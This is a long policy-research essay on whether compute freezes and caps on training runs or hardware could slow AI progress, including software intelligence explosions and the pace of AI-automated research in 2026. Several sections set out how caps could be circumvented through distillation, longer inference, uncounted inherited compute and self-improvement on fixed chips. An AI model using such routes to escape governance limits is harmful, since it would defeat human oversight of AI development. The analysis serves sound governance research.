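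1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

which is the value of λ/β that the appendix borrows. With the shares the other way round, the result would be 1.10. Labour's share should therefore be about 0.33, which lengthens the doubling time to about ten years.

The slip hardly affects the case that the appendix does consider, in which compute growth halves. With Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute growth, this halving cuts time horizon growth by about 43% under one value of α and 47% under the other. In a freeze, by contrast, labour is the only input still growing, so halving its share makes the doubling time twice as long. The growth rate of staff matters just as much. At Ho and Whitfill's faster rate of staff growth, a labour share of 0.33 gives a doubling time of just under six years.

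All of these figures describe the long run, and a freeze is the case in which the long run takes longest to arrive. While compute is growing quickly, software settles into its long-run growth rate within months. Once compute stops, the old momentum takes years to die away. Suppose that software efficiency is improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze begins, which is Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate, and that β is 1, a value chosen for illustration because the paper gives only the ratio λ/β. The rule for software progress then gives these results:

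| With compute frozen | Labour share 0.67 | Labour share 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of time horizon | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 3.8 years | 5.8 years |
| Long-run doubling time | 5.1 years | 10.4 years |

If β is between 0.5 and 2, the first doubling takes about 1.6 to 4.1 years. The starting rate is also uncertain. The paper's 95% interval for software progress is about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

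In the example with β equal to 1, the time horizon grows about threefold in the first five years of a freeze, compared with about 380-fold at the historical pace. By these numbers, a complete freeze on research and development compute would greatly slow the growth of AI capability but would not stop it. If a dangerous system were only one doubling away, the freeze would delay it by about two years.

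### AI researchers in place of human ones

Staff can't keep growing 1.6-fold a year for long. At that rate, a developer would have 110 times as many people after a decade, and it would have little reason to hire them without new chips for them to use. If hiring stopped as well, the equation would give zero long-run growth.

But if AI systems can do researchers' work, research labour (L) could grow much faster than any company hires. Under the long-run equation, it would have to grow about 60-fold a year at a labour share of 0.67, or about 4,000-fold at 0.33, for the time horizon to keep doubling every seven months on frozen compute. A burst of growth that fast might be possible when AI first automates research, but sustaining it for years on the same chips would be much harder, since every copy of an AI researcher also needs compute to run.

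The equation may also overstate how far labour can replace compute. It assumes some substitution is possible at any scale, but real research might stall once researchers have more ideas than they have compute to test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this using data from four leading developers and got opposite results from two versions of their analysis.

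The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives AI labour a much larger role. In the model, AI first automates coding, which helps less and less because developers run short of compute for experiments. AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, so software progress can speed up even when compute growth doesn't. In some of the group's simulations, this feedback leads to superintelligence within months of automated research, while in others it stalls until more compute arrives. The group calls many of the model's inputs intuitive guesses.

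METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the same model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing, so it supports the idea that AI labour will matter but doesn't show how much that labour could achieve if compute stopped growing.

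### What a cap on research compute might gain

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. The estimate assumes that companies comply, which auditors would have to check.

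Much of the gap between a one-year delay and doubling times of five or ten years is due to the policy rather than the model, because a company's total compute can keep growing under the cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so a 15% cap would cut the compute for that research to slightly less than a quarter of its former amount. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, capability research would return to its old amount in about 12 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, this policy would therefore also delay progress by about a year, and progress would eventually return to its old rate.

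The models give different results if total compute also stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress becomes very slow without AI labour. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress can accelerate on the chips developers already have if research taste improves fast enough. In that case, a freeze slows only the early stages.

The timing of the delay matters as much as its length. In August the AI Futures Project simulated its stricter proposal, the compulsory compute shares that leave about 5% of compute for capability research. The limits began once AI had fully automated coding, and the group assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities. Most of the delay came at relatively low levels of capability. The group would prefer it to come later, when progress is more dangerous and safety researchers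 could get help from more capable AI systems.

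## How much can be gained below a cap through better methods?

Forecasts about a compute freeze and the useful life of a cap on training runs both depend heavily on how fast software improves, since developers under a cap can still look for better methods.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

For some years, the usual estimate was that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about three each year. It came from a 2024 study of 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's central result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 2024 study covered only pretraining. Its lead author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, now has a best guess of 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says these numbers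 might change from day to day.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, got higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). His data gave 16× or about 60× a year, depending on how he averaged them. He forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through those models. The slope is the rate of progress at that score. The method's weakness is that each line depends on a handful of models. The compute requirement fell 2× a year at one score and almost 30,000× a year at another. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that took an enormous amount of compute to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute about a week later, although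 software had not improved tenfold in that week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, his higher figure fell from 57× to 44×, while the lower one stayed at 16×.

He also checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year. However, some of the apparent saving was a shift from training compute to inference compute, because the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and costs more to run despite its smaller size.

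The other method fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the software. They estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, then attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to b. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k comes from only twelve models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply 5× and 4× a year, while the third implies 20×. The equation also assumes that better software helps equally at every size of training run.

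Both methods rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute and on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the benchmark. Neither uses good data on post-training compute. The evidence supports gains of several-fold a year, but not a specific figure.

### How long a cap would last

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today, and governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Better methods must cut the compute required 100-fold before a developer can reach the capability without breaking the cap. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln 100 / ln g years.

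MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At a third of their peak speed, those chips perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Better methods would have to cut the compute needed for a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP 600-fold before the chips could complete it in that time.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10²⁴ FLOP run is enough | Time until 16 H100s could do the training in a year |
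|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 50× | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

Governments could keep lowering the cap, and Barnett considers this necessary in *The Closing Window* if it becomes possible to train dangerous models under the existing one. But if better methods cut the compute needed by 10× a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²¹ within three years to preserve the original margin. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²¹ FLOP in about two days.

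The rate of gain also depends on whether any model already has the capability. Scher's figures describe catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The 60× row therefore applies best to abilities that some model above the cap already has, and a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would leave many such models in existence. The lower rates are a better guide for abilities that no model has reached.

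All the times in the table assume that software would go on improving at its old rate under the cap.

### Whether a cap would slow software progress

Researchers need compute to develop new methods, so a cap could slow the progress that would make the cap less effective. Barnett (2025) investigated the size of this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. He used the original papers to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments behind each innovation and the speed of the hardware.

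A cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have excluded only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Either cap would have allowed the transformer, since the experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips.

A cap on FLOP and a cap on hardware exclude different kinds of work. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, usually because they are faster ways to do the same arithmetic and researchers can check them without training a whole model. They may still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, would pass any cap on FLOP, but its tests used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

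Barnett's count leaves out some of the compute that innovation takes. Papers seldom report the failed experiments that preceded a success, and the large-scale trials that show a method is worth adopting often appear in later work. But researchers who were short of compute could run smaller experiments or run their chips for longer. The compute used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so a given cap would exclude more of the newer methods. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

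His count also gives every innovation equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the contributions of several innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers with and without particular refinements, and compared them with LSTMs, the design transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.) Refinements to the transformer since 2017 made it somewhat more efficient, by about the same factor at every scale.

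Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that software at that scale had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Both changes matter more in larger runs.

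When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, training larger models can be measured as software progress. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger ones. The transformers' advantage over LSTMs trained with the same compute would have grown every year, so the usual methods would have recorded steady software progress even though nobody had invented anything new. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, uses this example to argue that the 3× estimate is mostly an artefact. A cap on training compute would immediately end this kind of progress.

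*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version. Its example amounts to the formula

capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stops growing, better algorithms help only until A equals T. The paper adds that researchers under a long-term limit might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. They would have trouble finding the other kind, because a method that shines only in large runs can look unremarkable in small ones.

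The case for scale dependence involves extrapolating far beyond the experiments. In the earlier version of the paper, the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP (less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs), and the projection ran to 10²³, at least five orders of magnitude further. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to how LSTMs scale, and that better tuning might narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on training data and did not study innovations made after 2023.

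### Progress when the training budget is fixed

Data may be the larger source of improvement. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold over the period, while better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two together cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57× a year. At that rate, the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the earlier example would last about ten years.

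A comparison in the sceptical essay gives a similar figure. Nanochat, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for $73, matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6 and more efficient use of hardware cut it by another 2.5. That leaves a factor of 40 for better algorithms and data, or about 1.7× a year.

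These two results suggest that methods improve more slowly at a small, fixed training budget than the headline rates imply. But both leave out most of post-training, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They expect careful data filtering to help small models more than large ones, but point out that developers can only filter the existing web so many times.

Larger surveys of released models also find that compute matters most at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of frontier performance to training compute. Below the frontier, methods made far more difference. The compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and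 almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. A cap could therefore slow the frontier considerably and still do little to stop developers from reproducing older abilities with much less compute.

The rate also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the highest score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematics, the limit kept rising.

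Anthropic's experience gives less reason to expect a cap to work. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on each run would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, although it might have blocked other runs that helped develop the methods. The long-run rate of software progress under a cap is uncertain, but developers already know several ways to make a model more capable without another large pretraining run.

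### Further training for reasoning

After pretraining, a developer can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems in writing before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early success. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its highest setting. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%.

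In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, so the estimate is a guess. If it is right, spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek published clearer evidence for its R1-Zero model, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from about 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

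Gains from so little compute may be hard to repeat. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, which could continue only until it made up most of the training budget. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, released that July. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, put the reinforcement learning at about 10²⁶ FLOP and saw no significant improvement from it. A cap that counts reasoning training will limit it once it reaches that scale.

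### Longer thinking

A model can also perform better by using more compute on each problem. Ord reports that increasing inference compute tenfold can help as much as increasing pretraining compute 3 to 10 times, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times the normal inference compute.

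At Ord's exchange rate, closing the 100-fold gap in the earlier example would take between 100 and about 16,000 times the usual inference compute. If the gains did not level off first, someone could reach the dangerous capability on the day the cap began by using that much more compute per answer.

Results from 2026 suggest that newer models make better use of long thinking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they allowed each attempt 5 million to 30 million tokens (short pieces of text), 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. Scores kept rising well past the usual limit in advanced mathematics, specialist knowledge and command-line computer work. Scores also rose substantially on the cybersecurity tests,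 which had even larger limits. Gains on the other benchmarks were smaller. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so tests with small budgets can increasingly understate what a model can do.

Part of the improvement came from letting models submit answers repeatedly. In some tests, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each answer was correct. Unsolved problems often have no such check, though in hacking or programming it can be easy to see whether an attempt worked.

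Longer thinking does not always lead to a better approach. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models through post-training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, extra tokens helped the agents refine their initial strategy but not find a better one.

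### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Developers can also use a strong model to write synthetic training data. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text that GPT-4o had generated, and producing synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

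When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, compute rules usually count only the student's training run. Under such a rule, a developer could distil an existing model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP into a student that stays below a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. The student would normally be no better than its teacher, so this would spread existing capabilities without advancing the frontier.

Distillation could advance the frontier if developers combined it with longer thinking. They would let a model think at length, train a second model to give equally good answers quickly, then repeat the process with the second model. DeepMind used this approach for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. After 40 days, it had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Even without searching through possible moves, it played at a professional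 level.

Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so progress is easy to measure. Good answers are harder to recognise in many of the tasks language models handle. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have made the method work for language models. It may work in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results, but not elsewhere.

### Which gains each cap would catch

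| Source of improvement | Cap on the FLOP of a training run | Cap on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Blocks only tests and uses that need a run above the cap | Slows experiments |
| Reasoning training | Counts it fully only if the total includes the original model | Slows training |
| Longer thinking | Misses it | Limits how many problems models can work on at once |
| Distillation | Misses the teacher unless the rule counts it | Slows both the teacher's output and the student's training |

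Aguirre's rules on inherited compute would close the gaps for reasoning training and distillation. They would be hard to apply to a student model trained on another company's model, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Counting rules also do not limit the gains from letting a finished model think longer, or from connecting it to search tools and programming software.

A hardware cap covers more because every method in the table needs chips, but it still doesn't set a maximum capability. If a developer's chips can run a million copies of a model normally, they can run 100 copies that each use 10,000 times as much compute. Running so few copies would greatly reduce how much work the model could do across an economy, but it might not stop somebody who needed only a few answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. Inference is also easier than training to spread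 across sites, so the cap would have to cover cloud providers and users as well as AI developers.

Better software would weaken a hardware cap too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that software improvements alone cut the cost of reaching a fixed GPQA Diamond score by about 3.2× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. At that rate, the same chips could handle about ten times as many such problems after two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this trend to distillation from increasingly capable frontier models. If that is correct, a cap that stopped frontier models from improving would eventually slow the fall in inference costs, though developers could still distil existing models.

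## Could AI systems keep improving themselves on a fixed supply of compute?

A hardware cap limits how many chips a developer has, but not how much the software on them can improve. This matters more as AI systems take over AI research. If a new method halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, and all of them can look for the next method. In a software intelligence explosion, each round of this loop is faster than the last, even with no added chips.

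### When the loop speeds up

Each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the one before, because new ideas get harder to find. Whether AI systems can improve themselves fast enough to make up for this depends on the returns to software research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

If r is 1.5, doubling the total research done makes software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the additional researchers finish it sooner. If r is 0.5, the chips can run only 1.4 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes longer. Each doubling is therefore faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. In the rule for software progress that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use, r equals λ/β.

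### How far labour can replace compute

This argument counts only researchers, who also need compute to test their ideas. A standard formula from economics describes a process with two inputs:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, α is the weight on labour, and Y is the pace of software progress. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease of substitution as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a large supply of one is of limited use without the other.

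*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, works through an example with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. If today's labour and compute are both 1, Y is also 1. As labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^−5, or 32, so in this example no number of AI researchers could make software progress more than 32 times as fast as today.

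| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

Forethought reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speedup in software progress somewhere between 2 and 100 times. If software improves 3× a year, better methods would take 4.2 years to close a hundredfold gap between the compute a cap allows and the compute a dangerous capability requires. At twice that pace they would take about two years, and at 32 times about seven weeks, although the pace would probably fall as ideas became harder to find. A compute bottleneck protects a cap well only if the ceiling is low and the cap covers experiments as well as training runs.

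### Evidence from four developers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should buy far more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. They measured how strongly compute per employee responded to this relative price, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

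Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, at 2.58. That makes the two substitutes, so a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on progress. But as models grow, the experiments that researchers need may have to grow with them, so a second version of the estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet wages have still become a smaller share of spending. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and frontier-sized experiments almost perfect complements. Adding researchers would then achieve almost nothing without more of those experiments.

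The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Because the second version controls for training compute, this assumption also holds research compute fixed, and only headcount can vary. Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest that the ratio differs between companies.

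The two results have opposite implications for a hardware cap. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion on fixed compute in each case:

| Labour and compute are | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r is above 1 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | r multiplied by labour's share of research input is above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Each advance makes the next one easier to find |

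Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because it would mean that a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. A hardware cap should therefore prevent self-improvement from accelerating if labour and compute are complements, but if they are substitutes and r is above 1, progress could accelerate even while every developer obeyed the cap.

### Why the ceiling could be high

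Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher. Some of its reasons cast doubt on the estimates from other industries. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates are therefore unreliable, but they could be either too high or too low.

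There are also reasons to think the ceiling is higher. Over long periods, companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Reorganising might take a factory years, but it might take fast AI researchers only days or weeks. AI researchers could also become smarter and faster, while the industrial estimates cover only increases in the number of workers. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

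Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu's second version directly challenges this, since it assumes that only experiments near the frontier count. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed as a result.

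That reply is less convincing if much of the measured progress came from using a few old innovations at larger scale, as experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest. Growth in training compute could then have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. It bases this judgment on intuition and conversations with AI researchers. It also argues that AI could improve by several routes, some of which don't need compute-heavy experiments, so a bottleneck would have to block all of them. Overall, it estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

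### Estimates of r when compute is fixed

Ho and Whitfill estimated r, or λ/β, at 0.95 from OpenAI's growth in compute and staff. This is close to 1, but compute was growing quickly during the period they studied. If compute is fixed and σ equals 1, only labour's share of the input can grow, so the figure to compare with 1 is a third as large, about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also used the number of published papers as the research input and got higher values of r, 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, but a third of either is still well below 1.

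The result depends heavily on how fast software improves. The 0.95 assumes a rate of 3× a year. At 10× a year, which is now Ho's best guess, r would be 2.0, or about 0.67 with compute fixed. On the same assumptions, r with compute fixed would pass 1 only if software improved more than roughly 32× a year. That rate is high but within Ho's 80% interval, which extends to 50×.

Research input may have sped up as much as software progress, in which case the faster progress wouldn't raise r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

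In his own article for Epoch AI, Ho adds that existing estimates of r may be too high because they attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers' work. After weighing both corrections, he thought an explosion less likely than before, and put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at roughly 15%.

A second Forethought analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gave a higher estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then adjusted for post-training, fixed compute and the exhaustion of easy ideas. Many of these adjustments are judgement calls, including the doubling, without which the same steps give about 0.6.

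Even an r below 1 could be bad news for a cap. Forethought assumes that full automation of AI research would immediately make software progress 8 times as fast, and its simulation then holds compute constant. Software efficiency normally doubles four times a year in the model. With the other settings at their medians, Forethought's rules give these results for the first year after automation:

| r at the start, with compute fixed | Doublings of software efficiency in the first year |
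|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 23 |
| 0.6 | about 11 |
| 0.3 | about 6 |

At 0.6, the loop is already slowing down, but the first year still brings nearly three years of software progress at the ordinary pace. Most of that comes from the initial jump, whose size is a guess. Forethought's range is 2 to 32 times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, argues that a single r is not enough, because AI must improve in two ways and the returns on each must exceed 1. In its model, AI must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks that only people can do will limit overall progress. It must also do each task with less compute, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

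*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but the paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Another reason for caution is that the model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments. Replacing the 1.1 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation with the paper's figure for efficiency growth, 0.92 a year, gives an r of 0.80, or about 0.26 with compute fixed.

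### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI progress sped up before AI systems could do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of general capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop, so these trends are weak evidence of self-improvement.

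Evidence from inside the companies is more relevant. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how automated each was. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude led.

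In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). From August to October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

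This is the best evidence so far that automated research is accelerating progress. It doesn't show that the acceleration would continue if compute were frozen, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. METR also found that the gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

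Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported. Progress may have sped up in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps improve each release without changing the long-run trend. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but neither comes from an outside evaluator.

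*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

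The margin is less secure than it looks, because the 15% threshold assumes that software improves 3× a year. If software improved 10× a year and research input grew as before, the threshold would be about 7%, and the staff's estimate would exceed it. But according to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a true twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Staff surveys are also a poor basis for this calculation. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

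Estimates also differ on how much more productive staff would need to be to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that five-fold faster labour would be enough. This is largely the same dispute about bottlenecks.

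AI agents working alone have so far run into diminishing returns quickly. METR tested how much they could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on human labour continued to produce improvements. If that pattern holds for other research, running many more copies of today's agents would add little.

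### Getting more from each experiment

If experiments are the bottleneck, researchers can make faster progress by choosing better ones. Halving the compute needed for each result is equivalent to doubling the supply. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this reasoning in a benchmark that measured how much experiment compute AI models and human experts each needed to reach a given score on eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them.

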